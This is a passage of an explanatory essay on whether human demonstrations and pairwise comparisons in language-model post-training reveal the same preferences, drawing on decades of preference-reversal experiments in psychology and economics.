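# When demonstrations and pairwise comparisons disagree about what people want from AI

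## Two ways of telling a model what people want

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text, much of it from the internet. This gives them wide knowledge but not the habit of answering questions well. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, which has used two kinds of human evidence to show the model what people want from it. People write answers for the model to imitate, and they pick the better of two answers the model has written. Developers usually treat both as evidence of the same preferences, which is safe only if writing and picking bring out the same preferences. In experiments going back half a century, psychologists have found that asking people in two different ways can bring out opposite preferences.

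Suppose a company hires Ruth to help train a model. On Monday she gets the prompt "My landlord won't give my deposit back. What can I do?" and writes four sentences telling the tenant to ask in writing for an itemised list of deductions, set a date for the reply, keep copies, and go to the small claims court if the date passes. On Thursday she gets the same prompt with two answers from the model to choose between. One is about as short as hers, but starts with the court. She picks the other, which runs to a page and has headings, a sample letter and a line of sympathy at the top.

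Her four sentences are a *demonstration*, an example of the wanted behaviour that a person produces. Her pick is a *pairwise comparison*, a person's judgment of which of two options, shown side by side, is better. The two seem to conflict, because she wrote a short, dry answer when she could have written anything, then rejected one like it three days later. Maybe she would have included a sample letter too if she'd had an hour instead of ten minutes. Maybe the letter only seemed important to her once she compared an answer that had one with an answer that didn't. Or maybe she clicked carelessly and would pick the short answer tomorrow. Whoever trains the model should respond differently in each case, but the data look the same in all three.

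### From Ruth's answers to a trained model

The standard method uses demonstrations first and comparisons second. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a family of models that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired one team of about 40 contractors to both write the demonstrations and compare the model's outputs.

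Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Developers take a prompt and a demonstration and adjust the model to give a higher probability, at each point in the answer, to what the person wrote next. Training maximises the average of log π(a | s), where s is the text so far, a is the next piece of the demonstration, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gives to that piece. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) classes this as behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, which goes back to a 1980s self-driving system that copied human drivers. The average doesn't include the answers Ruth did not write. The page with the sample letter loses probability only because her own words gain it, as gibberish does. Ouyang and colleagues had demonstrations or similar material for about 13,000 prompts.

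The next step is to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, and people compare them. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, and the team trained the reward model on those pairs.

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects that number to people's choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

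P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Say the long answer about the deposit has reward 2 and the short one has reward 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so Ruth would pick the long answer with probability 7.39/10.11, or 73%. If the gap between the rewards were 3, the probability would be 95%, and if it were 0, 50%. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Training uses the formula in reverse to find the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If people chose the long answer 73 times in 100, the best-fitting gap is about 1.

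Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so they don't set the zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting all rewards until the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. The shift changes no ranking, but it illustrates how casually the recipe puts written answers on a scale that came from choices.

In the last step, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and score) moves the model towards answers that score well. The comparisons, the reward model and this final training together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A penalty grows as the model drifts from the version produced by supervised fine-tuning. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), one reason for the penalty is that the reward model is accurate only on answers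 like the ones it learned from. Because of the penalty, the demonstrations still influence the finished model, which is a compromise between a high reward and closeness to a model that imitates written answers.

Rafailov and colleagues propose direct preference optimization (DPO), which defines an answer's reward through the language model itself. The reward is high when the model in training gives the answer a higher probability than the starting model did. Developers can put this definition into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

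Adding comparisons to the training produced answers that the contractors liked better. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest model trained on demonstrations alone about 73% of the time. This result can't show that comparisons capture what people want more accurately than demonstrations do, because the contractors' preferences were also measured by comparisons.

In the same work, the model was already getting worse at predicting unseen demonstrations after one pass over the training demonstrations. Further passes nevertheless raised both its reward-model score and the preference ratings people gave it. The team trained for 16 passes and chose the final version by reward-model score, so where the two measures disagreed, they followed the one built from comparisons. The disagreement may simply reflect overconfidence, which can worsen a model's prediction score without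 making its writing worse.

### Who writes and who judges in 2026

Other models have since replaced much of the human labour in this recipe. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reports that AI-written answers have "largely won" as material for fine-tuning, since few human writers can match them at scale. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA's report on its open models of October 2026, describes fine-tuning data that are mostly synthetic. The chat answers come from recent Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models, which other companies developed, and Kimi K3 wrote the worked solutions in mathematics and science.

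Judging has also shifted toward language models, though less completely. Many developers now use a judge model that reasons about the answers in words before scoring them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such judges handled new cases better than Bradley-Terry reward models and were harder to game. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), an AI judge compares every possible pair of the model's answers to a prompt. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model altogether for tasks with no automatic check. Instead, the model in training grades answers itself against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, after learning from a small number of human annotations.

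Human comparisons can still enter indirectly, through the data used to train an AI judge. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* learned from HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, and from visitors' votes on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. Lambert adds that the leading labs treat their human preference data as an advantage that competitors can't easily copy, even though a human judgment costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI judgment costs less than a cent.

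A lab's demonstrations may therefore carry the habits of Kimi or Qwen, while its comparisons come indirectly from people. If the two disagree, the disagreement may be between a model and some people, in which case nothing we could learn about Ruth would explain it. Her case is relevant where people still both write demonstrations and judge comparisons. According to Lambert, these cases include the seed data used to generate synthetic data.

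Lambert also reports a rule of thumb from the early debates over AI judges that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data have little noise but a lot of bias. The claim about human data is open to doubt. It holds if people's judgments scatter around a stable preference. But if the act of comparing systematically shifts what people pick, human data are biased too, and a large dataset will make that bias hard to notice.

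### What the recipe takes for granted

A preference, as economists use the word, is an ordering, such as Ruth preferring answer A to answer B. A utility is a number given to each option so that the preferred option always has the larger number. The reward in RLHF serves as a utility. The usual justification for such numbers is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person can compare any two options, has no circular preferences, and meets two further conditions about gambles between options, then a single utility function represents that person's preferences. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of the same course that RLHF relies on this theorem even though essentially none of its conditions hold for the data, because preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular when the options are complex. In *The History and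 Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) list the more basic assumptions behind RLHF, starting with the assumptions that human preferences exist and that all of them can be measured. They note that some behavioural economists doubt the first of these.

The theorem's conditions concern the preferences a person has, but don't cover how anyone finds out what they are. Anyone who merges demonstrations with comparisons as evidence for one reward also assumes *procedure invariance*, which means that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same order of preference. Physical weight behaves like this. The same stone comes out heavier whether you compare two stones on a balance or weigh each in turn on a kitchen scale.

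People can be inconsistent without violating procedure invariance. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If all pairs were equally hard and the contractors interchangeable, each contractor would have picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for this inconsistency because it models choices as probabilities. Random error also averages out over many choices. If Ruth's true rate of picking the long answer is 73%, an estimate from 100 of her choices will typically be off by 4 percentage points, and one from 10,000 choices by less than half a point. Careless clicks pull the rate towards 50% but not past it, so the long answer still comes out ahead.

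Collecting more data doesn't resolve a systematic reversal. Suppose Ruth answers the deposit question afresh on many days and writes a short answer 80% of the time. On as many other days, she compares a short answer with a long one and picks the long one 70% of the time. Ten times as much data would estimate the same two percentages more precisely, which would only make the contradiction clearer. A developer who pools the two kinds of data will still get a ranking, but which answer comes first may depend on how many demonstrations and how many comparisons the budget covered. The agreement rate among contractors wouldn't reveal the problem, because it only measures how well comparisons match other comparisons.

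Would one person's demonstrations and comparisons imply the same ranking of answers if each were collected in unlimited quantity? Unlimited data would remove the noise, and using only one person's data excludes disagreement between people and between people and models.

Unlike a comparison, a demonstration doesn't rank answers until somebody adds a rule for interpreting it. The simplest rule is that Ruth prefers the answers she writes more often, and the general formula that covers both signals is a refinement of this. The rule fails when she lacks the skill to write the answer she would prefer. Lambert gives the standard argument for collecting comparisons, which is that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. If Ruth doesn't know how to draft a legal letter, the lack of one in her demonstrations isn't evidence that she doesn't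 want one. A fair test must either use only answers she could write or measure the limits of her skill and account for them.

It also has to give her the same instructions for writing and comparing, which is easy to get wrong. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, then asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If they had changed the priorities between writing and comparing, preferences could have appeared to reverse even though nobody's had changed.

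Most of the evidence against procedure invariance comes from other tasks. In the classic experiments, people chose between two gambles and also put a price on each, or they did matching, which means filling in a missing value to make two options equally good. On Monday, Ruth wrote an answer. Like someone naming a price, she produced a response instead of selecting one, and she had no rival answer in front of her. That is some reason to expect her to weigh things differently than on Thursday. But a price is a single number on a shared scale and takes seconds to name, whereas her answer was a piece of writing with no such scale, and it took effort, which by itself favors short answers. Explanations of the old preference reversals that depend on money or numbers may therefore not apply to her. Effort and skill hardly matter when people name prices, but here they could produce a gap that the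 original experimenters had no reason to look for. The direct test would have the same people write and judge answers to the same prompts, under the same instructions and more than once.

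## Experiments in which choices and prices contradict each other

Two psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, ran a test of this kind with gambles in place of written answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had the same people answer in two ways about the same options, and they predicted how the answers would come apart. One of their pairs of bets looked like this:

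- P bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- $ bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The P bet offers a high probability of a small win, and the $ bet offers a low probability of a large one. Their expected values, the average winnings per round over many rounds, are almost the same. The P bet's expected value is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the $ bet's is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

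Participants first saw the bets in pairs and picked the one they would rather play. Later they saw each bet alone and named a price for it. If both answers reflect the same preferences, people should price the bet they picked higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected many people to pick the P bet but price the $ bet higher, because they had found in earlier work that choices depend mostly on probabilities and prices mostly on amounts of money.

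In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In the second, 74 students named the highest price they would pay to play, and the analysis covers 66 of them. Nobody in these two experiments gambled. The third experiment had only 14 participants, but they played for money and went through every choice and every price three times. Before the final round, the experimenter reminded each participant of his earlier answers and urged him to change any that didn't reflect how he felt.

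| Experiment | After picking the P bet, priced the $ bet higher | After picking the $ bet, priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

The effect was weaker with buying prices because buyers offer less than sellers ask, and a $ bet leaves sellers a lot of room to ask for more. On average, sellers in the first experiment priced the $ bets $3.56 above their expected value, while buyers in the second priced them 4 cents below it.

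### Could it be carelessness?

People who answer carelessly also contradict themselves, but we would expect their contradictions to go in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic modeled such errors. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the P bet, r the probability of an error in choosing, and s the probability of an error in pricing. The predicted reversal then has probability p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s), and the opposite reversal has probability pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s. The difference is (2p − 1)(s − r), which is zero if people make errors equally often in both tasks or if their true preferences are evenly split between the bets.

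That leaves two cases in which most contradictions would run in the predicted direction. Either nearly everyone truly preferred the P bet, chose carefully and priced almost at random, or nearly everyone truly preferred the $ bet, priced carefully and chose almost at random. Lichtenstein and Slovic solved the equations for their data and found that p(1 − p) would have to be at least 0.27 in each experiment, which is impossible because p is a probability and p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25. The students in the first experiment didn't report feeling indifferent either. They rated the strength of their preferences from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and their choices of a P bet averaged 3.10 when they later contradicted them and 3.06 when they didn't.

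### A student defends his answers

After the third experiment, Lichtenstein interviewed participants and tried to talk them out of their reversals. In the transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, a student discusses two bets. The P bet offered a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1/36 chance of losing 100. The $ bet offered an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance of losing 150. Their expected values are about 386 and 385 points.

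He picked the P bet all three times, but each time he priced it at 400 points and the $ bet higher, at 500, then 650, then 550.

He said he couldn't have asked for more than 400 points for the P bet, because that is all it pays. He justified the 550 as roughly a third of the 1,600-point prize, because he had roughly a one-in-three chance of winning it. But a third of 1,600 is 533, and this calculation leaves out the 150 points he would lose most of the time. He explained his choice by saying he liked to go with "the sure thing". He found the pattern strange but had no qualms about it.

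Lichtenstein suggested that the participant lower his price for the bet from 550 to less than 400, which would have made his answers consistent. The participant replied that this wouldn't be right, because the bet wasn't worth less.

She then tried a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look fine to him but together cost him money. He buys the $ bet from her for 550 points, his stated price. He swaps it for the P bet, which he likes better. He sells her the P bet for 401 points, one more than his price. Now she has both bets back and 149 of his points, and they can start again. He immediately agreed that his answers didn't fit together but still couldn't say which was wrong. He said that a price of 399 for the $ bet would have made him look rational, but he wouldn't really have sold it for that. He considered changing his choice instead, then admitted that he would still be happier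 playing the P bet.

Of the 11 participants interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after the money pump, and two refused to change any. One participant said that his view of the $ bet shifted when he saw it alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something." Ruth also had no other answer to compare with hers when she wrote her four sentences.

### A casino and two sceptical economists

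College students playing for small sums may not try very hard. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972; journal version 1973), Lichtenstein and Slovic moved the experiment to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where people played with their own money and a professional dealer ran the games. Over ten weeks, 44 people completed 53 games. Seven were dealers, and the others included a mathematician and a sheep rancher. One game ended in a win of $83.50 and another in a loss of $82.75.

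When these players picked the P bet, they priced the $ bet higher 81% of the time (185 of 229 pairs). When they picked the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher 10% of the time (25 of 255).

The casino version also included bets that lose money on average, each made by exchanging the wins and losses of a good bet. Players could pay the dealer to get out of them. These bad bets tested whether people had originally asked high prices out of a bargaining habit, or because they enjoyed playing the bets and wanted to keep them. With bad bets, both tendencies would work against the predicted reversal, in which players pick the $ bet and then give it the worse price. This reversal occurred in 76% of the pairs where players had picked the $ bet, compared with 20% for the opposite reversal. These figures leave out about a third of the pairs of bad bets, mostly because the player had put a positive price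 on one bet and a negative price on the other.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott said openly that they had designed their experiments to discredit the finding as a problem for economics. They first listed many ways in which the psychologists might have produced an artefact. Participants might not have cared about their answers, so Grether and Plott paid one group a flat fee and let another play for real money. They played out only one decision per person, because people who have already won something may take different risks. They let participants say that they were indifferent. In case the word "selling" prompted people to bargain, they asked some participants in a second experiment for the sum that was exactly as good as the bet, without mentioning a sale. They also recruited outside psychology classes,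 in case people who expect tricks from psychologists behave oddly.

Grether and Plott's bets included the pair from the interview, with 100 points now worth a dollar. People who had picked the P bet priced the $ bet higher 56% of the time in the flat-fee group and 70% of the time in the group playing for money. Reversals in the opposite direction occurred 10% and 13% of the time, respectively. Grether and Plott had tested whether low motivation explained the effect, but it was larger when people played for money. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes the pattern as easy to replicate and quite difficult to eliminate.

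### Which answer is out of line

When a person's choice between two bets contradicts the prices they gave, their choices may go in a circle, with the prices reflecting them faithfully. Their choices may also be consistent, and a price may be wrong. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these cases in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by adding a third option, a sure sum of money, to each pair of bets.

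Suppose Ruth picks a 70% chance of $15 (the P bet) over a 30% chance of $40 (the $ bet), but then prices the P bet at $8 and the $ bet at $14. We then ask her to choose between each bet and a certain $10, an amount between her two prices. If her prices are right, she should prefer the $ bet to the $10, and the $10 to the P bet. She can answer the two questions in four ways, and each points to a different fault.

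| Ruth's two further choices | What went wrong | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|
| $ bet over $10, and $10 over P bet | Her prices match her choices, but her choices go in a circle | 10% |
| $10 over both bets | She priced the $ bet too high | 66% |
| Both bets over $10 | She priced the P bet too low | 6% |
| $10 over $ bet, and P bet over $10 | She priced the $ bet too high and the P bet too low | 18% |

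The method can identify the cause of a reversal only when the sure sum falls between the person's two prices. Circular choices explained 10% of the reversals that Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman could classify. In 84%, the person had priced the $ bet too high, sometimes while also pricing the P bet too low.

"Too high" means higher than the person's own choices imply. Loomes and Pogrebna object that this treats choices as the standard for judging prices, and they decline to say which kind of answer reveals what people truly prefer. They also argue that the researchers fixed the sure sums in advance, so they may have missed circular preferences that would have shown up at other amounts. They add that the payment scheme, described below, rewarded people only for ranking the bets correctly, so people had no reason to get the size of each price right.

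### Why prices follow the prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the contradiction to *anchoring*, in which people pricing an attractive bet start from the prize and adjust downwards for everything else, but not far enough. A 33% chance of $16 needs much more adjustment than a 99% chance of $4, which needs hardly any. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, because they can compare the bets feature by feature.

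The 49 pairs in their second experiment varied enough to check this. The bigger the $ bet's prize was relative to the P bet's, the more people priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes was almost uncorrelated with which bet they picked (−0.03). The difference between the two bets' possible losses correlated at 0.82 with the number of people picking the P bet, but it made no difference to prices.

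Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990), in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, proposed a more general account called *scale compatibility*, in which people give more weight to an attribute expressed in the same units as their response. For example, people pricing a gamble in dollars would give extra weight to its prize, which is also in dollars, but not to its probability of winning. They observed the same tendency when people predicted market values and course grades, and found support for it in decisions about money paid at different times, so the account isn't limited to gambling. A separate explanation, the prominence effect, is that people give extra weight to the most important attribute when they choose.

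A small change in weight is enough to reverse an order. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, used a simple formula for the value of a bet:

U = log p + α log a

Here p is the probability of winning, a is the amount, and α is the weight on the amount. The best-fitting weight averaged 0.77 for participants' choices and 1.03 for their prices. Consider a P bet with an 84% chance of $20 and a $ bet with a 24% chance of $70, which both have an expected value of $16.80. Without the logarithms, the formula becomes p × a^α. With the weight for choices, the P bet scores 8.4 and the $ bet 6.3. With the weight for prices, the P bet scores 18.4 and the $ bet 19.1, so the order reverses. The average weights predict this reversal but underestimate its size. They put the $ bet ahead by only 70 cents, whereas participants who had picked the P bet twice later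 priced the $ bet about $10 higher on average.

Kim and colleagues also tracked where 24 participants looked during 100 choices and 100 pricing decisions. In 37% of pairs, participants picked the P bet twice and then priced the $ bet higher. They did the opposite in less than 1%. While choosing, people looked at a bet's probability 4.3 times on average and at its amount 3.9 times. While pricing, they looked at the probability 6.1 times and at the amount 6.7 times. This shift in gaze is consistent with people giving amounts more weight when pricing, though the differences are modest and people may look more at whatever they already consider important. Testing whether looking changes the weights would require controlling where people look.

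If matching units cause the reversals, changing the units should make reversals less frequent. *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this happened when Collins and James (2015) asked people to value a bet by naming a probability of winning some other prize instead of a sum of money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky changed the prizes instead, replacing cash with things such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%. That reduction supports scale compatibility, but more than half of the reversals remained even though the prize and the price had no unit in common. Written answers have no dollar prize, so the 24% rate is more relevant to them.

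The participant who blamed the lack of anything to compare the bet with gave an explanation similar to salience theory, an economic account in which a large prize stands out more when a bet appears alone. If that is right, reversals should shrink when people can see the other bet while pricing. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel (2022), in *Attention and salience in preference reversals*, tested this in two preregistered experiments, with 256 people online and 64 in an eye-tracking laboratory. The more participants looked at the other bet, the less they asked for a $ bet, but the effect was small and reversals stayed as common as before. So the difference between choosing and pricing doesn't come from whether the second bet is on the screen. If the same is true of writing, showing Ruth a rival answer while she writes wouldn't bring her demonstration into line with her comparisons.

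Anchoring probably isn't the whole mechanism either. If some people habitually adjust too little from the prize, those who ask a lot for one bet should also ask a lot for the other. Loomes and Pogrebna found only a weak rank correlation, 0.28, between people's prices for a P bet and a $ bet.

### Payment rules and markets

The most technical objection concerns how experimenters pay people to encourage honest prices. In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic used a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964. The participant names a selling price for a bet, and then a roulette wheel generates a counteroffer. If the counteroffer is at least as high as his price, he sells the bet for that amount. Otherwise he plays it. His best policy is to name the bet's true value to him. Suppose that value is 400 points. If he asks for 550 and the counteroffer is 500, he keeps the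 bet when he could have sold it for more than it is worth. If he asks for 300 and the counteroffer is 350, he has to sell it for less than it is worth.

That policy is best for him if he obeys expected utility theory. But the random counteroffer makes the bet part of a larger gamble, and someone who evaluates that larger gamble as a whole, in a way the theory rules out, might do better by stating a different price. Several economists argued in the 1980s that reversals could be a by-product of this procedure.

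Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman answered the objection with the payment scheme that Loomes and Pogrebna later criticised. They drew a pair of bets at random. Half the time the participant played the bet he had picked, and half the time the bet he had priced higher. They made no counteroffer, and only the order of the prices mattered, but the reversals persisted. The objection also can't explain the reversals in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first two experiments, which had no counteroffers.

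Markets reduce reversals more. Collins and James describe how Cox and Grether reduced them in 1996 by replacing individual pricing with markets with several participants. This is good evidence that some reversals depend on people naming prices on their own, but weaker evidence that the market revealed preferences they already held, since people in a market can also adjust their prices to those of others. Collins and James point out that the change turned an individual decision into a market setting.

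Watching bets play out helps less. In Kim and Hoffman's *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, people watched the lotteries being played before making any decisions. Those who chose the P bet then asked more for it, on average, than for the $ bet. The usual reversals became rarer but were still more common than the opposite kind. Someone like Ruth gets neither correction, because nobody trades against the answers she writes and she doesn't see what happens to the tenant who follows them.

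### People who would answer differently tomorrow

In the carelessness model, each person has one true preference but sometimes makes mistakes. A more serious version of the noise objection replaces the true preference with a probability of taking each option, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Loomes and Pogrebna show that this can produce contradictions that are more common in one direction than the other, even when preferences don't change between tasks.

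In a hypothetical group of 100 people, each person is equally likely to choose either option when offered any two of a P bet, a $ bet and a certain sum. If the sum is then raised slightly, they still choose the $ bet over it 27% of the time, because their choices about that bet are more variable, but they choose the P bet over it only 7% of the time. The chance that someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet, the $ bet over the sum and the sum over the P bet is 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.93, or about 13%. The chance of the reverse cycle is 0.50 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 3%. An experimenter who asked each question once would see about 13 people make the first cycle of choices and 3 make the reverse, and might report a systematic effect.

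The remedy is to ask each question many times. In Loomes and Pogrebna's main experiment, 184 people chose eight times between an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50. They also chose four times between each bet and each of eight sure sums. A person's choices imply that a bet is worth the sum at which they take the bet half the time. In between these choices, participants also valued each bet directly four times, using a slider that started at zero. The instructions avoided mentioning prices, buying or selling.

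Loomes and Pogrebna found the classic reversal in 12 people when they inferred values from repeated choices, and in 117 when they used the median of each person's direct valuations. In each case, one person showed the opposite reversal. On average, the same people valued the $ bet at £6.55 by their choices and £18.32 by their direct answers. They valued the P bet at £8.18 and £8.87 respectively, so they overpriced it slightly too, whereas Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman had found some underpricing.

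Of the 184, 127 picked the P bet all eight times, which also rules out the idea that people price carefully but choose at random. Eighty-five of those 127 valued the $ bet above £12, the most the P bet could pay.

People were very consistent within each method. Those who gave one $ bet a high direct value also gave another $ bet a high value, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the direct value of a $ bet and the value implied by choices about the same bet had a correlation of 0.17. How much more a person valued the $ bet than the P bet in direct valuations was unrelated to the same difference in their choices (0.005). So even a careful developer could fit one set of utilities to the choices and another to the prices, find that each predicts new answers of its own kind well, and not notice the conflict until comparing them.

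Shi and colleagues also tested whether people randomise on purpose when they know they can't decide. Participants could pay 0.10 yuan to pick an option themselves or let a computer pick at random for free. Most let the computer decide over some range of values, which shows that a lot of the variability is deliberate. Shi and colleagues then simulated the experiment a million times. Models with separate processes for choosing and valuing reproduced both the number of reversals and their lopsidedness well, while models with a single random process behind both reproduced neither.

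Unsteadiness still plays some part. In another replication, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) found in *Preference Reversals* that people took longer over choices they later contradicted. Slow choices are often close calls, so some reversals may involve bets that people found hard to rank, even if the students in 1971 described their preferences as strong.

The same pattern has appeared in language models. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with 28 pairs of gambles and four models: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The models frequently chose the P bet but put a higher value on the riskier one, and their choices and valuations often disagreed even at the highest reasoning settings. They may have learned this from human writing, which includes fifty years of articles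 about these experiments. Whatever the cause, a developer who replaces Ruth with a model can't assume that the model will give the same ranking however it is asked.

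## Experiments on choosing, matching and judging one option at a time

Preferences also reverse when there is no luck involved and nothing for sale. The best-known case is a problem about road deaths in Israel that Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, put to two groups of people. About 600 people were dying in traffic accidents each year, and the transport ministry was considering two programmes:

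- Programme X would cut deaths to 500 a year and cost $55 million a year.
- Programme Y would cut deaths to 570 a year and cost $12 million a year.

One group chose between the programmes, and 67% chose X, which saves more lives. The other group did a matching task. They saw the same description with the cost of X missing, and filled in the cost that would make X as good as Y.

People who do this never say which programme they prefer, so the researcher has to infer it. If Ruth fills in $40 million, she considers X at $40 million as good as Y at $12 million. But X really costs $55 million, which makes it worse than the $40 million version, so she must prefer Y. Any figure below $55 million implies a preference for Y, and any figure above it implies a preference for X. The inference assumes only that people would rather pay less for the same programme and that if they consider A as good as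 B, and B better than C, they prefer A to C.

Only 4% of the matching group gave figures that implied a preference for X. Tversky and colleagues called this pattern the *prominence effect*, in which the most important attribute (here, lives) counts for more in choice than in matching.

### How a change in weight flips a preference

Their explanation is the *contingent weighting model*. It gives an option with attributes x and y the value

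U_m(x, y) = α_m F(x) + β_m G(y)

where m is the method of asking. F and G turn lives and money into value, and they stay the same however one asks. Only the weights α and β depend on the method. Doubling both weights leaves the order of the options unchanged, so what matters is the ratio α/β. If x is the more important attribute, the prominence effect means that this ratio is higher in choice than in matching.

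For the road problem, let F be the number of lives saved, let G be minus the cost in millions of dollars, and set β to 1. Then α is the value of a saved life in millions of dollars. X saves 100 lives and Y saves 30.

| Value of a life (α) | Score of X | Score of Y | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700,000 (0.7) | 0.7 × 100 − 55 = 15 | 0.7 × 30 − 12 = 9 | X |
| $500,000 (0.5) | 0.5 × 100 − 55 = −5 | 0.5 × 30 − 12 = 3 | Y |

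X costs $43 million more than Y and saves 70 more lives, so people who value a life at more than about $614,000 ($43 million divided by 70) should prefer X, and those who value it at less should prefer Y. Someone who values a life slightly above that figure when choosing and slightly below it when matching will choose X but give a matching answer that favors Y, even though nothing else about their values has changed.

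The same formula converts a matching answer into a weight. If c is the cost, in millions of dollars, that Ruth fills in for X, then 100α − c = 30α − 12, so α = (c − 12)/70. Her answer of $40 million gives a weight of $400,000 a life.

The model attributes the whole disagreement to one ratio, which is a stronger claim than "answers depend on the question". In its simplest version, choosing multiplies everybody's weight on lives by the same factor, so the people who care most about lives in one task also care most in the other. Loomes and Pogrebna's gambling results give some reason to doubt this, since people's direct valuations of a $ bet were barely related to the values their choices implied. A shared shift in weight can explain why a group reverses on average but still predict poorly what any one person will do.

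### The same problem during the pandemic

Maaravi and Heller (2021), in *Studying the prominence effect amid the COVID-19 crisis*, repeated the road problem on 22 April 2020, early in the first British lockdown. They changed the road deaths to Covid deaths in a small British town and the dollars to pounds, but kept the numbers. They asked some of their 420 online participants to imagine being policymakers in the treasury, asked others to imagine being policymakers in the health ministry, and gave the rest no role.

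| Participants | Chose X | Gave a matching cost that implied X |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and colleagues, road deaths | 67% | 4% |
| Maaravi and Heller, no role | 47% | 2% |
| Maaravi and Heller, health ministry | 41% | 3% |
| Maaravi and Heller, treasury | 31% | 5% |

The replication is weaker than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, health concerns were more prominent in choice unless people had been primed to think about finances, but X didn't get a majority in any group. Maaravi and Heller suggest that the start of the lockdown made money more salient than usual. Still, the prominence effect only requires X to do better in choice than in matching, and among people with no role it did so by 45 percentage points.

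The matching answers make it hard to accept Maaravi and Heller's conclusion that policymakers should match options instead of choosing between them because matching helps them weigh everything. People with no role filled in an average of £16.2 million for X. By the formula above, this values each of the 70 extra lives at (16.2 − 12)/70, or about £60,000, while programme Y spends £400,000 for each life it saves. People seem to have started from the £12 million they were shown and gone up a little, much as sellers of bets start from the prize and come down a little. If so, matching is biased too, and part of the gap between the tasks comes from people undervaluing lives when they match.

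One way to check this is to leave a different number blank. By the same logic, someone who fills in deaths instead of costs should give deaths extra weight, which would shrink the gap. Maaravi and Heller didn't try this because Tversky and colleagues had already found the effect whichever attribute was missing. So a pull towards the number on the screen may inflate the effect, but it can't fully explain it.

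### People who contradict their own matches

In the road and Covid problems, different people did the choosing and the matching. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, had the same people do both. In one scenario, about 1,000 Swedish cancer patients will die within a year unless they get treatment. One treatment costs 1 million kronor per patient, and 1% of patients die during it. Nobody dies from the other treatment, and participants filled in the cost per patient that would make the two equally good. Later in the survey, they saw the scenario again with their own figure filled in and had to choose between the two treatments.

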